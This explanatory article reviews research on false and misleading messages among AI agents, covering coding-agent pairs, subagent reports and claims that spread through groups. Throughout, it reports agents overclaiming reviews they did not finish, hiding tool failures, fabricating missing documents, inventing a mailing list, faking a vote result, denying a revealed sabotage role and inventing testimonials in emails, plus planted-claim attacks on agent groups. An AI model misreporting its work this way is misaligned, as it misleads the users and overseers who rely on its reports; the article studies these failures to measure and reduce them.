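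People independently labelled 50 of the runs, and their labels matched GPT-5's in 48. This is good evidence that GPT-5 could apply the list of symptoms, but it doesn't test the separate judge that counted hallucinations. It also isn't strong evidence about broken commitments, because at a rate of 3.7%, a sample of 50 would contain only about two. GPT-5 could have missed both and still matched the human labels in 48 runs.

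The most common symptom shows how a pair of agents can fail without any false statement. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), an article based on interviews with the researchers, uses one such exchange as its main example. One agent had to add a text pattern for GUIDs, a type of identification code, and warned its partner that adding the same pattern would cause a merge conflict. The partner replied that it would add the complete section, "your guid type" included, and it did. Its pattern was incorrect, survived the merge and failed the tests.

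To find out why pairs failed, the researchers read 50 failed runs themselves and assigned each to one of three causes:

- In 42%, an agent had clearly described its work, but its partner carried on as if that work did not exist (a failure of expectation).
- In 32%, an agent did not do what it had promised (a failure of commitment).
- In 26%, the agents did not get the necessary information across, for example because a question went unanswered (a failure of communication).

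With only 50 runs, the order of the three causes is uncertain. The 95% interval is about 29% to 56% for expectation and 16% to 40% for communication. An agent can break a promise without claiming to have kept it, so the 32% for commitment is not the share of failures caused by false reports. This helps to explain why commitment is the underlying cause in about a third of failures, while broken commitments are the main symptom in fewer than one in 25.

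### Do agents trust each other too little?

Khatua and colleagues hypothesize that the failures of expectation come from what they call the trust paradox. Developers train models to be cautious about claims they can't check, since a user may be trying to mislead them. But agents working on separate branches have to rely on such claims from each other. When its partner reports a new handler at line 50, an agent may look for it in its own copy of the code, find nothing, and go on working as if the handler did not exist.

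If this is right, we should see agents express doubt about their partners' reports or ask for proof, but the cases in the paper mostly show something else. The partner in the bypass case believed a report that it should have questioned, and in the Jinja case both agents relied on status messages. In the GUID case, the partner repeated the other agent's plan back to it, which suggests that it understood the plan but didn't take it into account. The researchers chose these few examples to illustrate different points, so the examples can't show how common distrust is.

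If distrust of work they can't see were the main obstacle, pairs should also improve a great deal once they can see each other's work. *AgentRoom* (2026) tested something close to this by having coding agents edit one shared set of files. The files stayed consistent, but the agents still pursued incompatible intentions, and the gains came from adding explicit coordination. Making the work visible therefore seems to have helped less than the hypothesis predicts, although much of the scoring relied on a language model's assessment of quality and the experiments covered only four kinds of server software.

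A simpler explanation than distrust is that the agent neglects what its partner told it. An agent keeps rereading its own files, which don't reflect its partner's work. A message from twenty steps earlier may influence the next edit less than the file the agent has just opened. Distrust and neglect would produce the same duplicated code, but an experimenter could distinguish them by pausing the agent and asking what its partner has changed. An agent that doubts the report should say so, while one that answers correctly and then writes the same function again is neglecting the report.

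It would also be useful to compare agents that work at the same time with agents that take turns. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) includes both arrangements. When agents take turns, the second starts from the first one's finished code, so it can read that code and doesn't need to trust a report.

### Human pairs and newer models

In the later version of the paper, which appeared at the Conference on Language Modeling in October 2026, Khatua and colleagues compared the agents with pairs of human developers who worked under the same constraints. The human pairs solved nine tasks in ten, while the agents solved three in ten. The tasks are therefore well within reach of a pair that coordinates properly, and the difficulty of splitting a job between two workers doesn't fully explain the January results.

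The later version also covers only tasks where each agent can complete its own feature alone. Even the best models failed about half of these when working in pairs. Some of those failures may be ordinary variation, since an agent that solves a problem once may not solve it again. If each agent repeated its success 85% of the time, both would succeed in only 72% of attempts, which would still leave a large part of the failures unexplained. The new list of problems still includes inaccurate messages and broken commitments, and adds trouble with version control, the software programmers use to share and combine their work.

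Newer models have not removed the gap. In *Relic* (2026), a single agent running Claude Opus 4.6 solved 26 of 47 tasks from the benchmark, while two agents running the same model in the standard paired setting solved 13. But the pair solved 28 when the researchers organised it with their own system, which also gives each agent one feature and has no permanent leader. According to Stanford HAI, the CooperBench researchers believe that models need to be trained to collaborate and that better prompts won't be enough. The *Relic* result suggests that changing how the agents work together can also close the gap, at least for this model and this small set of tasks.

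In *TeamBench* (2026), using a team of agents improved results on tasks where a single agent struggled and worsened them where a single agent already did well. But in CooperBench, the loss from working in pairs was largest on tasks of medium difficulty.

Scores on the full benchmark are now much higher. *Relic* lists 59% for the best published pair of equal agents that could share code through version control, 74% for the best published team with a leader, and 79% for its own system. These figures can't be compared directly with the 28% that GPT-5 pairs achieved in January, because they cover only 469 of the original 652 tasks. The researchers found the other 183 to be broken. If those tasks were already broken in January, some of the early failures were not the agents' fault, although the single agents faced the same tasks. The current instructions in the CooperBench code repository also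 describe running the tests on each agent's own final version of the code, whereas the January study ran them on a merged version.

These newer scores all measure whether the finished code works, not whether the messages were true. Two agents that can inspect and combine each other's branches may succeed despite a false report, because the agent that receives it can find the mistake before building on it. Higher scores therefore don't show that agents now misinform each other less often, and the rates of 2% to 7% apply only to models from 2025.

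## Can a subagent's report be trusted?

A coding agent with a large job often hands parts of it to subagents. A subagent is another run of a language model with its own instructions and context window. It reads files or runs commands, then sends back a summary. This saves space in the main agent's context window, which receives a paragraph instead of the contents of thirty files. But the main agent doesn't see the work, so it relies on the summary to decide what to do next.

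Suppose a user asks an agent to check 90 files for security problems, and the agent divides them among three subagents. One subagent opens 24 of its 30 files and replies, "I reviewed all 30 files and found nothing serious." The main agent then tells the user that it has reviewed all 90. This main agent could check the files itself, unlike the agents in CooperBench, which could not open each other's branches. But reading all 30 files itself would defeat the purpose of delegating.

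Researchers have mostly measured hallucination in the last message in this chain, the report to the user, and all the main figures below come from such reports. They are relevant here because a subagent is the same kind of model doing the same kind of work, and a main agent that sees only a summary is in much the same position as the user. However, a model may write differently for another agent than for a person, so the rates may be different for subagents' reports.

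### Did the agents read the files?

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, compared agents' final reports with logs of what the agents had read. Their test, OverclaimBench, consists of five file-review tasks:

- auditing the security of a billing service (100 files);
- reviewing the configuration of a company's computing infrastructure (100 files);
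- deciding whether a payments service is ready for release (221 files);
- checking a collection of mathematical proofs (240 files);
- planning a software team's next stretch of work from its backlog (519 files).

The researchers planted one to four defects in each set of files, such as a disabled fraud alarm. They didn't break any tools, and they checked that each set fitted into the context window of every proprietary model they tested.

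Twelve models attempted each task 20 times, except that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code tasks, which left 1,140 runs. A program counted a file as touched if at least one line unique to that file had reached the agent, even as a search result. By this lenient test, agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs (67.9%).

An LLM judge then received each incomplete run's report and a list of the files the agent had and had not touched. It sorted the reports by what the agent had told the user about the unfinished work.

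| What the agent did and reported | Runs | Share of incomplete runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | – | 32.4% |
| Left files untouched and claimed a full review | 409 | 52.8% | 58.2% |
| Left files untouched and didn't say so | 213 | 27.5% | 42.0% |
| Left files untouched and said so | 152 | 19.6% | 76.8% |

Smyth and colleagues call a report misleading if it falsely claims a full review or doesn't mention that the review was incomplete. Of the incomplete runs, 80.4% produced a misleading report. Only the false claims are message hallucinations in the sense used here, because an omission needn't contain a false statement. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra truthfully wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service, but didn't mention that it had never opened 85 of them.

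Models differed widely in their balance of overclaims and omissions. Grok-4.6 made explicit overclaims in only 9.8% of its incomplete runs, by far the lowest rate, but failed to mention the gap in another 65.9%. Claude Opus 5 never silently left the gap out, but claimed a full review in 59.0% of its incomplete runs. Claude Opus 5 misled its user least often, but a benchmark that counted only false statements would rank Grok-4.6 first.

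An agent that falsely claims full coverage may have skipped anywhere from a little to nearly all of the material. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read them all in full. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it.

The touch test also misses some false claims. Of the runs that touched every file, 17.8% read fewer than half the lines. GPT-5.6-sol touched all 240 proofs, read 57% of their lines and reported that it had read all 240. It found all three defects, and the run counts as complete.

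The tasks, however, were harder than much everyday work. The researchers chose large, deeply nested collections partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce overclaims. The 67.9% and 80.4% figures therefore apply to demanding reviews rather than to agents' reports in general.

The researchers ran the judge eight times on each incomplete run, and it gave the same label all eight times for 91.1% of them. Most of the disagreements were about whether a report had claimed full coverage or just didn't mention the gap, which doesn't affect the 80.4%. This shows that the judge is mostly consistent, but not whether its labels are correct.

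### What the missing files cost

Smyth and colleagues checked whether each run caught the defects planted in its files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 720 of 1,237 defects (58.2%), while agents that touched every file missed 342 of 1,055 (32.4%).

The agent writes its report after it has finished reading, so the false claim doesn't cause it to miss defects. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had received all the relevant lines, and 1.8% when any of those lines were missing. The false claim does harm by discouraging the user from looking again.

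Agents that honestly admitted a gap missed 76.8% of the defects, the highest rate of any group. There are good reasons not to count this against honesty. Admissions were more common in the proof task, where agents often failed to notice defects even when they read the right lines, so the comparison is partly between hard and easy tasks. An admission, like an overclaim, also comes after the work is done and can't affect what the agent found. Measuring the value of honesty would require keeping the work the same and changing only the report.

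The reader of an honest report also knows when the work is unfinished. In one run, Claude Opus 5 reported that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line and named a group of 113 unread proofs as the main gap. It had found two of the three bad proofs. A main agent that received this report from a subagent could send another subagent to read the rest. If the subagent had claimed to have read every proof, the main agent would have had no reason to do so.

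Reading a file doesn't guarantee an accurate report either. When the researchers gave a model one defective proof and asked it to sign off on it, some runs approved the proof. In those reports, the model wrote the faulty step in its correct form without mentioning the change, and claimed that every step was justified. This would be especially hard to catch after delegation, because a main agent that read only the report would see a valid argument.

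### What happened when agents had to delegate

In the original runs, most agents could choose whether to use subagents. Claude Sonnet 5 used them in 61 of 100 runs and Claude Fable 5 in 44. Among their runs with incomplete reviews, 55.8% of those with subagents contained explicit overclaims, compared with 74.1% of those without. But the models' use of subagents varied by task, so the difference may come from the tasks.

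Smyth and colleagues therefore tested three Claude models and three GPT-5.6 models in 1,200 further runs. They told the agents in half the runs to give substantial parts of the work to subagents and combine the findings, and the agents in the other half to do everything themselves.

| | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Files touched (average) | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Lines read (average) | 67.0% | 87.3% |
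| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews, out of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| – claimed full coverage | 207 | 98 |
| – omitted the gap | 69 | 85 |
| – admitted the gap | 66 | 12 |

When agents delegated, they read more and found more of the defects, and the number of misleading reports fell from 276 to 183. Assuming that complete reviews didn't mention a gap, 52% of the reports that disclosed no gap had one when agents worked alone, compared with 31% when they delegated. A user who had to rely on an agent's report was therefore better off, on average, with the agents that delegated.

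Claude Sonnet 5 was the exception. Its misleading reports rose from 45 to 48 out of 100, even though its average file coverage rose from 72.0% to 93.2%.

Among the reviews that stayed incomplete, however, agents failed to disclose the gap in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 61% to 96% when they worked alone. The 83% figure is for Claude Opus 5 and represents five of only six reviews.

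These counts are not enough to conclude that delegation makes agents less honest. Nearly all of the drop in admissions came from the Claude models, since the GPT models rarely admitted a gap in either condition. With subagents, Claude Fable 5 had 35 fewer incomplete reviews and 20 fewer admissions, while Claude Sonnet 5 had 17 fewer incomplete reviews and 20 fewer admissions. Delegation may have helped these models complete the kind of review whose gaps they would otherwise have admitted, so that the reviews still incomplete were the kind they tend to misreport. Comparing the two conditions within each task would help to test this, although some of the groups would be very small.

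### Which agent introduced the false claim?

Another possible reason for the missing admissions is that the main agent didn't know about the gap. In the example of the 90 files, the user could receive the same false sentence in any of these cases:

- The subagent claims to have read all 30 of its files, and the main agent repeats the claim.
- The subagent reports that it read 24, and the main agent leaves this out.
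- The subagent describes only what it found, and the main agent assumes that it read everything.
- The main agent forgets to assign six of the files to anybody.

OverclaimBench can't distinguish between these cases because its judge didn't see the messages between the agents. The judge saw only the finished work and a list of touched and untouched files, which a program compiled by pooling everything the main agent and its subagents had read. Smyth and colleagues define an overclaim as a statement that conflicts with evidence in the agent's own context. But when a subagent has misreported its reading, the evidence against the claim is in the subagent's context, and the main agent's context supports the claim. The report to the user is a message hallucination in both cases, because the full event record contradicts it. However, a more candid main agent would fix the problem only when the main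 agent itself had misrepresented what the subagent reported.

The researchers collected the subagents' session records, which should make a better test possible. A checker could compare each subagent's summary with that subagent's log, then compare the final report with the summaries. The share of false summaries would show directly how far a main agent can trust them.

So far, there is only isolated evidence about where the errors enter. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which an agent was trying to find out why an audio program was silent. A delegated assessment suggested that one component might not be receiving any sound. In its final report, the agent stated as fact that this component produces a stream with no audio, although no test had isolated it as the cause. The assessment was suitably cautious,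 but the agent dropped that caution when it wrote the report.

Main agents may also pass on subagents' claims without checking them. Before releasing Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, Anthropic asked another of its models, Claude Mythos 5, to compare a draft of the safety assessment with its internal discussions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 records that Mythos 5 objected that the draft didn't cover how Opus 5 behaves when it directs other agents. Mythos 5 wrote that internal reports and preliminary measurements suggested that Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

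Anthropic called the review "broadly reasonable" and plans to analyse subagents in future assessments. The statement gives no rate, so it establishes that the behaviour occurs but not how common it is or how often the relayed claims are false. Relaying a claim is not an error in itself. For example, "The subagent reports that it read all 30 files" is accurate even if the subagent is wrong, and it lets the user see where the claim came from.

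The same system card reports a substantial improvement in how openly Opus 5 discloses its own bad or lazy work, which fits its comparatively good result in OverclaimBench. In a later system card, Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 is less likely than previous models to claim falsely that it has completed a task. A model that reports its own work more accurately should be a better subagent, but it won't necessarily be better at checking other agents' work.

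### When a subagent can't do its part

The OverclaimBench tasks were all possible, but a subagent may also be given an impossible task, such as summarising a file it can't open. It then needs to report the failure to the main agent.

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* with 200 tasks in which they had sabotaged the tools or the files. "Upward" refers to reports from an agent to its human user, by analogy with employees who hide bad news from their managers. They define upward deception as reporting success when the record of the agent's actions shows failure. This is close to the definition of false success and, despite the name, doesn't require intent to deceive.

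| Obstacle | Behaviour | Average of 11 models |
|---|---|---|
| The file-reading tool is broken | Answers without reporting the failure | 62.5% |
| The file doesn't contain the answer | Answers without reporting the problem | 76.4% |
| The file can't be opened, but a similar one can | Uses the other file without saying so | 53.6% |
| There is no download tool | Doesn't report the failed download | 72.0% |
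| The document to download doesn't exist | Doesn't report the failed download | 60.7% |

The researchers knew each task was impossible, so their judge could assess the reports without a log, much as Dorbala and colleagues' judge could rely on the fact that the robot wasn't moving. The models are from 2024 and 2025.

In the last kind of task, agents also invented the missing document in 45.0% of runs and saved it under the requested name. This figure excludes runs in which the agent labelled the document as a stand-in. An unlabelled invention is worse for a main agent than a false sentence in a summary, because if the main agent opens the file to check the summary, it finds a plausible document that agrees with it.

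Some of the pressure to hide a failure came from the instructions, which for many tasks required an answer in a fixed format, such as one option from a list. For the three models in this part of the study, removing that requirement cut the rate of unreported failures from 88–95% to 48–73%. This is a concern for delegation because main agents often ask for results in a fixed format that is easy to combine. A subagent that must reply "A", "B" or "C" cannot report that a file didn't open.

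When Guo and colleagues instead told the agents not to guess and to report any problems, the rate for the same three models fell from 64–83% to 25–50%. The main agent was still left uninformed in at least a quarter of such cases.

In *DecepEval* (2026), agents deceived more often in all three kinds of task when their instructions urged them to report success than when the instructions were neutral. *AgentDecept*, which covers nine models, finds deceptive reports concentrated in runs with orders from an authority and in runs with damaged tools or files. A subagent can easily face both conditions at once, since it takes orders from the main agent and may be the only one to discover that a file is unreadable. Neither result shows how forcefully main agents phrase their orders in practice.

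### Reports from real projects

Benchmarks can exaggerate a problem by selecting tasks that provoke it. Yang and colleagues instead took their reports from SWE-chat, a collection of logged conversations between software developers and coding agents in public projects. They sampled 435 work reports and compared each with the log of the work before it. In 162 (37.2%), they found at least one unfaithful claim, meaning one that the log contradicts or does not establish. This definition is very close to that of message hallucination, except that these reports went to people rather than to other agents.

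Of the 162 reports, 62 contained one such claim, 43 contained two, and 57 contained three or more. The published accuracy figures for the researchers' automatic detector imply that about a fifth of the claims they assessed (roughly 480 of 2,356) were unfaithful.

Yang and colleagues classified a separate set of 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were inaccurate or unsupported. Most (69.3%) overstated what the work had achieved. Only 13 (3.8%) misreported whether or when an action took place or what it changed. In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done", but it had pushed to the wrong copy of the project. In another, an agent reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy" based on a health check that had tested the previous version.

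These cases show why asking a subagent for proof of activity is not enough. The tests and the health check were real, so a main agent that asked for evidence would have received it. It would also have had to check that the evidence applied to the right version in the right place.

The small share of misreported actions may be too low, because the 339 claims include only those that a user noticed. A user soon finds out that a feature doesn't work, but may never learn that an agent skipped twenty files. OverclaimBench used a program to look for the second kind of error and found that it was common.

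When users did notice the problem, resolving it took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent activity. The medians were three messages and 5.6 minutes. These times exclude pauses when the user was reading or thinking, so they understate how long users spent on the problem.

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts for cases in which an agent carried out a task in a way the user didn't expect. It found 6,623 such failures. In 679 of them (10.3%), the agent had misreported its own actions. One user discovered that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged after reporting otherwise.

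The 10.3% is a share of complaints, so it can't be compared with Yang and colleagues' 37.2%. People post about failures they have noticed and found annoying. Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users, and found no correlation between how often a kind of failure appeared on Reddit and how many users in the survey had experienced it.

In the survey, users read short scenarios and rated how serious each failure was and how easily they would notice it. They rated misreported actions among the failures that were both serious and hard to notice. They usually responded to misrepresentation by checking the agent's output by hand.

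A language model can do some of this checking if it has the log. Yang and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each report with its log and asked whether the report contained any unfaithful claims. It found 59.7% of those the researchers had identified. A version guided by their list of common errors found 87.0%, and 90.9% of its flags were correct. The researchers used human labels as the standard and warn that the labels and the detector may share some mistakes. Both versions could search the full log, so a main agent that receives only a summary would need to get the subagent's log before running the same check.

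## Do false messages spread through a group and make its task fail?

False messages can spread through a group of agents and make its task fail. In one experiment, planting false claims in a group of six agents cut its accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Without planted claims, errors in the same system shrank slightly as the agents talked. It is much less clear how many failures come from false messages that agents generate themselves, because most studies compare failed runs with successful ones, and a difficult task can cause both false messages and failure.

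### From a false message to a failed task

Suppose a testing agent writes "All tests pass" without running the tests, and a release agent is waiting to publish the software. The software has a bug that the tests would have caught. The message causes a bad release only if every step in this table happens.

| Step | What would break the chain |
|---|---|
| The release agent reads the message in time | The message arrives after the release or gets lost among others |
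| It believes the message | It opens the test log and finds no test run |
| It publishes because of the message | A rule requires a person's approval first |
| Nobody corrects the mistake in time | Another agent runs the tests before anyone installs the software |

If the first of the four steps had a 70% chance of happening, and each later step had a 70% chance of following the one before, the message would cause a failure only 24% of the time. A group can therefore exchange many false messages and still succeed. The message also does not change the outcome if the release agent would have published without it.

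Agents can also stop a false message from spreading by ignoring it. Many agents in CooperBench carried on as if their partner had written nothing, which blocks true messages as well as false ones.

Repetition and memory make a false claim harder to correct. If the release agent tells a third agent that the tests pass, the third agent now has two messages that agree, although both come from the same mistake. If the agents save the claim to memory, it can remain there after the conversation in which somebody might have questioned it.

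### Do errors grow along a chain of agents?

Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, tested whether errors build up as agents revise each other's work. They ran 500 chains, half with two agents and half with three, on ten topics such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Each agent received the original prompt and everything the earlier agents had written, then wrote an updated response.

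They scored each response in four steps:

1. A language model split the response into single claims, and a program removed duplicates and fragments.
2. A program measured how similar in meaning each claim was to the closest entry in a list of reference facts.
3. An LLM judge classified each claim as correct, an unsupported inference, a fabrication, a contradiction or inconsistent with its context.
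4. A formula combined the two results, giving more weight to similarity when the claims matched the reference list well.

The average over all claims gives a hallucination score between 0 and 1. This score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last in the three-agent chains, and from 0.413 to 0.345 in the two-agent chains. Accuracy, measured separately, also fell, from 78.9% to 76.9% in the three-agent chains and from 79.5% to 79.0% in the two-agent chains. The researchers also rated response quality from 0 to 1, and this rating dropped by an average of 0.017 per handover.

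According to the researchers, hallucination and accuracy can fall together because later agents remove true details along with false ones. They tracked individual claims from one agent to the next and found that the next agent corrected 35.2% of them, weakened 19.4%, kept 21.3% as hallucinations, made 7.3% worse and deleted 11.4%. It "overcorrected" 3.8%, meaning it distorted or needlessly removed a claim that had been right.

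The score may be part of the explanation. Under one of the paper's formulas, a claim that perfectly matches one of ten reference facts and has nothing in common with the other nine still scores about 0.4, so a score of 0.42 does not mean that 42% of the claims were false. Similarity in meaning is also a weak test of truth. A sentence with the wrong date for the fall of Rome closely resembles the correct sentence, while a true but obscure detail may resemble none of the reference facts. An agent that cut obscure details would therefore get a better score without correcting anything.

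The order of the models is a bigger problem. GPT-5.3's average score is identical, to six decimal places, to the average for the first agent in a chain, so GPT-5.3 must have started every chain. The average for LLaMA-3-70B, an older open model, is identical to the average for the third agent, so it must have finished every three-agent chain. The paper's main results therefore can't separate the effect of passing text along from the effect of switching models.

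Jamshidi and colleagues also ran the three models in all six orders, which helps to separate the effect of writing last from the effect of changing models. Chains that ended with LLaMA scored 0.263 and 0.271, and chains that ended with GPT-5.3 scored 0.326 and 0.338. GPT-5.3 scored about 0.42 when it wrote first, so writing last seems to have lowered its score by about 0.09. The other 0.06 or so of the original fall probably reflects the switch to LLaMA. Accuracy was about 79% whether GPT-5.3 wrote first or last, so the loss of accuracy may also come from LLaMA.

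Even a genuine fall would be weak evidence about reports of actions. An agent can check a false sentence about photosynthesis against what it learned in training, but it can't check that way whether the testing agent ran the tests. The researchers also planned to insert errors into early responses and follow them down the chain, which would have been more informative, but the paper gives no results for those runs.

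### What happens when somebody plants false claims?

The first author's companion study, *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026), does include planted errors. Six agents answered 1,317 factual questions over five rounds. In each round, every agent read the previous answers of the agents it was connected to and answered again. Many of the questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

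The study's amplification factor is the rate of false claims in the last round divided by the rate in the first, so a value below 1 means that the rate fell. The factor was 0.94 in ordinary runs. It was 1.28 when one of the six agents planted false claims in the first round, and 1.45 when the attack instead corrupted the checker of claims so that it tended to accept false ones.

Jamshidi also varied the number of planted claims, as a share of all claims:

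| Planted claims | Accuracy | False claims | Amplification factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.6% | 1.8% | 0.94 |
| 5% | 93.1% | 5.6% | 1.03 |
| 10% | 86.1% | 10.6% | 1.24 |
| 20% | 76.2% | 17.6% | 1.61 |
| 30% | 68.1% | 23.7% | 1.96 |

This is the most direct evidence that false messages can cause wrong answers. Accuracy fell steadily as the researcher added more falsehoods. The difficulty of the questions can't explain this pattern, because the researcher decided how many falsehoods to add.

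The evidence that the claims spread is weaker. At every level, the share of false claims rose by less than the share planted. With 10% planted, for example, it rose by 8.8 points. If the count includes the planted claims, they could account for the whole rise. The amplification factors suggest that errors grew from round to round, but the tables are inconsistent about how much. For the attack by a single agent, the round-by-round figures rise from 8.2% to 14.6%, a factor of 1.78, while the reported factor is 1.28. In the same attack, the rate at which agents adopted false claims fell from 18.3% in the first round to 15.0% in the second.

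The accuracy figures have a similar problem. In the single-agent attack, accuracy fell from 98.6% to 78.1%, but the paper doesn't specify whether this is the accuracy of the group's final answer or the average over the agents. If it is the average, a compromised agent that always answered wrongly would lower it by about 16 points without misleading any other agent.

How the agents are connected also seems to matter. Under attack, accuracy was 84.2% when the agents formed a ring, 80.8% when every agent could read every other agent's messages, and 79.5% when a few well-connected agents acted as hubs. In a ring, a false claim has to pass through several agents to reach the far side, and any of them can reject it.

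The planted claims came from an attack, so they may have been more persuasive or more numerous than agents' accidental mistakes. The study shows what false messages can do, but the 0.94 for ordinary runs suggests that accidental errors on factual questions usually don't grow.

### Do failed debates contain more errors?

In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied errors that arose without an attack. Their agents debated questions on subjects such as finance, medicine, ethics and programming. In most of the debates, the agents answered alone in the first round and then read each other's answers, explanations and confidence ratings for up to four more rounds. Of 7,300 debates, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer. Of these, 3,211 lasted more than one round, and the researchers used language models to label the errors in them.

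Only some of these errors are message hallucinations. The closest category covers weak, fabricated or unsupported evidence, which appeared in 567 of the failed debates (18%). Most of the others concern how the group handled an error. The researchers found that the group failed to recover from an error in 94.9% of the failed debates and reached agreement in a flawed way in 83.4%.

To see which errors distinguish failure from success, they also labelled 500 debates that ended correctly.

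| Error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Misuse of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Agreeing too early | 20% | 71% |
| Keeping a wrong interpretation after a correction | 8% | 60% |
| Any failure to recover | 37% | 94% |

At least one error appeared in 91.2% of the successful debates. Misuse of evidence, including fabricated evidence, was as common in successful debates as in failed ones. Pitre and colleagues conclude that success depends most on whether the group recovers from its mistakes.

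That is plausible, but the comparison probably exaggerates it. A debate that ends with a wrong answer has almost by definition left an error uncorrected. Also, the model that labelled the failed debates was told that they had failed and asked to explain why, while the model that labelled the successful ones was not told the outcome. Labelling both groups without revealing the outcome would be better.

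The agents' answers provide evidence that doesn't depend on these labels. Groups in which most agents began with the right answer ended with a wrong one 9% of the time, while groups that began without a correct majority ended with the right answer 34% of the time. Discussion therefore corrected more groups than it misled. Part of this gain may come from agents that gave no answer at first and supplied one later. On the medical questions, for example, 7% of groups began with a correct majority but 63% finished with the right answer. On ethics questions, discussion misled groups more often than it corrected them, because 17% of the groups that started right ended wrong and 11% of the groups that started wrong ended right.

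Agents that were right but outnumbered prevailed less often in larger groups. With three agents, a correct minority lost in 11.4% of debates and prevailed in 7.9%. With seven agents, it lost in 17.7% and prevailed in 2.5%.

Giving agents retrieved text as evidence made a much bigger difference, lowering the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that require combining several facts. The text could have helped agents reject false messages or prevented the mistakes in the first place, and the result doesn't show which.

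Pitre and colleagues also built a "trigger model", which uses the pattern of answers and confidence ratings so far to predict whether a particular kind of error will start in the next round. It does not identify which error triggered a failure. Tested on 304 debates, it predicted when agents would agree too early with an AUROC of 0.75 (guessing scores 0.5). Once a group had agreed too early, its agents were 2.8 times as likely to start ignoring a tool's result as agents in comparable debates. Pitre and colleagues note that such sequences don't establish causation.

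### The mailing list that never existed

A false claim has far more time to spread in the AI Village, where agents have worked together for months, than in laboratory debates, which end after a few rounds. AI Digest, which runs the project, gives each agent its own computer, internet access and a memory file. The agents share a group chat and work on open-ended goals set by AI Digest.

One of these goals was to organise a public event. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* describes how OpenAI's o3 invented a mailing list of 93 people and told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to look it up. Claude took this as an instruction to create the file and made an empty document with a suitable name. All four agents then spent four days trying to recover the list, although people repeatedly told them that it had never existed. According to AI Digest's timeline of the project, o3 also reported digital fingerprints for files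 that did not exist.

The other agents read o3's claim, believed it, searched for the list and saved the claim to their memories. A person who tried to correct them suggested that one agent had hallucinated the list and that all of them had then recorded it. The empty file probably reinforced the mistake because it looked like a trace of a real list.

The task did not fail completely. AI Village's *The Story of the World's First AI-Organized Event* records that 23 people came, against a goal of 100. The false claim clearly wasted time, but we can't tell how much it reduced attendance. The agents had also spent weeks failing to book a venue, until the organisers told them to choose a park.

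Memory helps to explain why the corrections failed. Kozobarich explains in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that agents in the Village must stop after every 40 actions and decide what to add to their memory files. When a file gets too long, the agent writes a shorter version. These summaries tend to keep conclusions and drop the doubts about them, so "o3 mentioned a list that I couldn't find" might become "recover the list". Kozobarich also describes agents that searched for an invented document and then interpreted a human correction as gaslighting. The agents had logs of their search, and they treated the search as evidence that the document existed.

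Corrections sometimes work when an agent checks the original source. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes a vote on whether o3 should keep leading the group. When asked for the result, o3 made one up in its own favour without checking. Claude 3.7 Sonnet looked at the real votes and found that 9 of 13 were against o3, which then gave up the position.

But a false message can displace a true one even when the agents have records to check. During a game in which some agents were secret saboteurs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accidentally revealed its role in the group chat. Claude Opus 4.5 noticed, and Sonnet denied writing the message. Another agent produced the timestamped logs, but some of the group could not find the message and began to doubt the evidence. Kozobarich writes that the agent that first noticed the admission ended up apologising for "amplifying unverified information".

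### Did the false message start the trouble?

Another case from the Village looks like a clear example of a claim that spread. The agents had built a tool that checks whether people qualify for benefits, and they offered it to charities. Heifer International declined. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported the refusal to the group but also described it as validation and "social proof". Several agents then exaggerated the claim in later emails, eventually telling other charities that Heifer was deploying the tool around the world.

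Claude Opus 4.1 had received its own rejection from Heifer and understood it correctly. Its memory file contained both the rejection and Sonnet's false claim, yet it repeated the claim in dozens of emails.

Sonnet's message probably explains why the agents chose Heifer as their example, but they might well have exaggerated without it. Tekofsky also examined emails about a puzzle game that the agents had made, and found that they had invented users and testimonials even though no misleading message had prompted them. One agent told journalists that many teachers already used the game with their classes, and another that major healthcare organisations had adopted it.

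Another error limited the damage. The agents wrote about 300 emails in the two projects, but they had made up most of the addresses, so only a few dozen reached anyone.

### Why other agents may not catch the mistake

Adding agents to a group should give it more chances to notice a false claim only if the agents check what they are told. People in groups sometimes leave a problem for someone else to handle, which is called diffusion of responsibility. Agents might do the same with a teammate's report, each acting as if another had already checked it. Adding agents could then increase the number of false messages without adding much checking.

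Agents may also check a claim in a way that adds no information. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) gave agents tools and exposed them to suspicious requests in a realistic setting. Kozobarich describes two agents that correctly rejected an attempt to manipulate them, but both relied on the same sign of identity. They then treated their agreement as an independent check, although an attacker who faked that sign would have deceived both. Some agents in the study also reported completing a task when the state of the system showed otherwise. Two agents that both trusted such a report would have the same problem.

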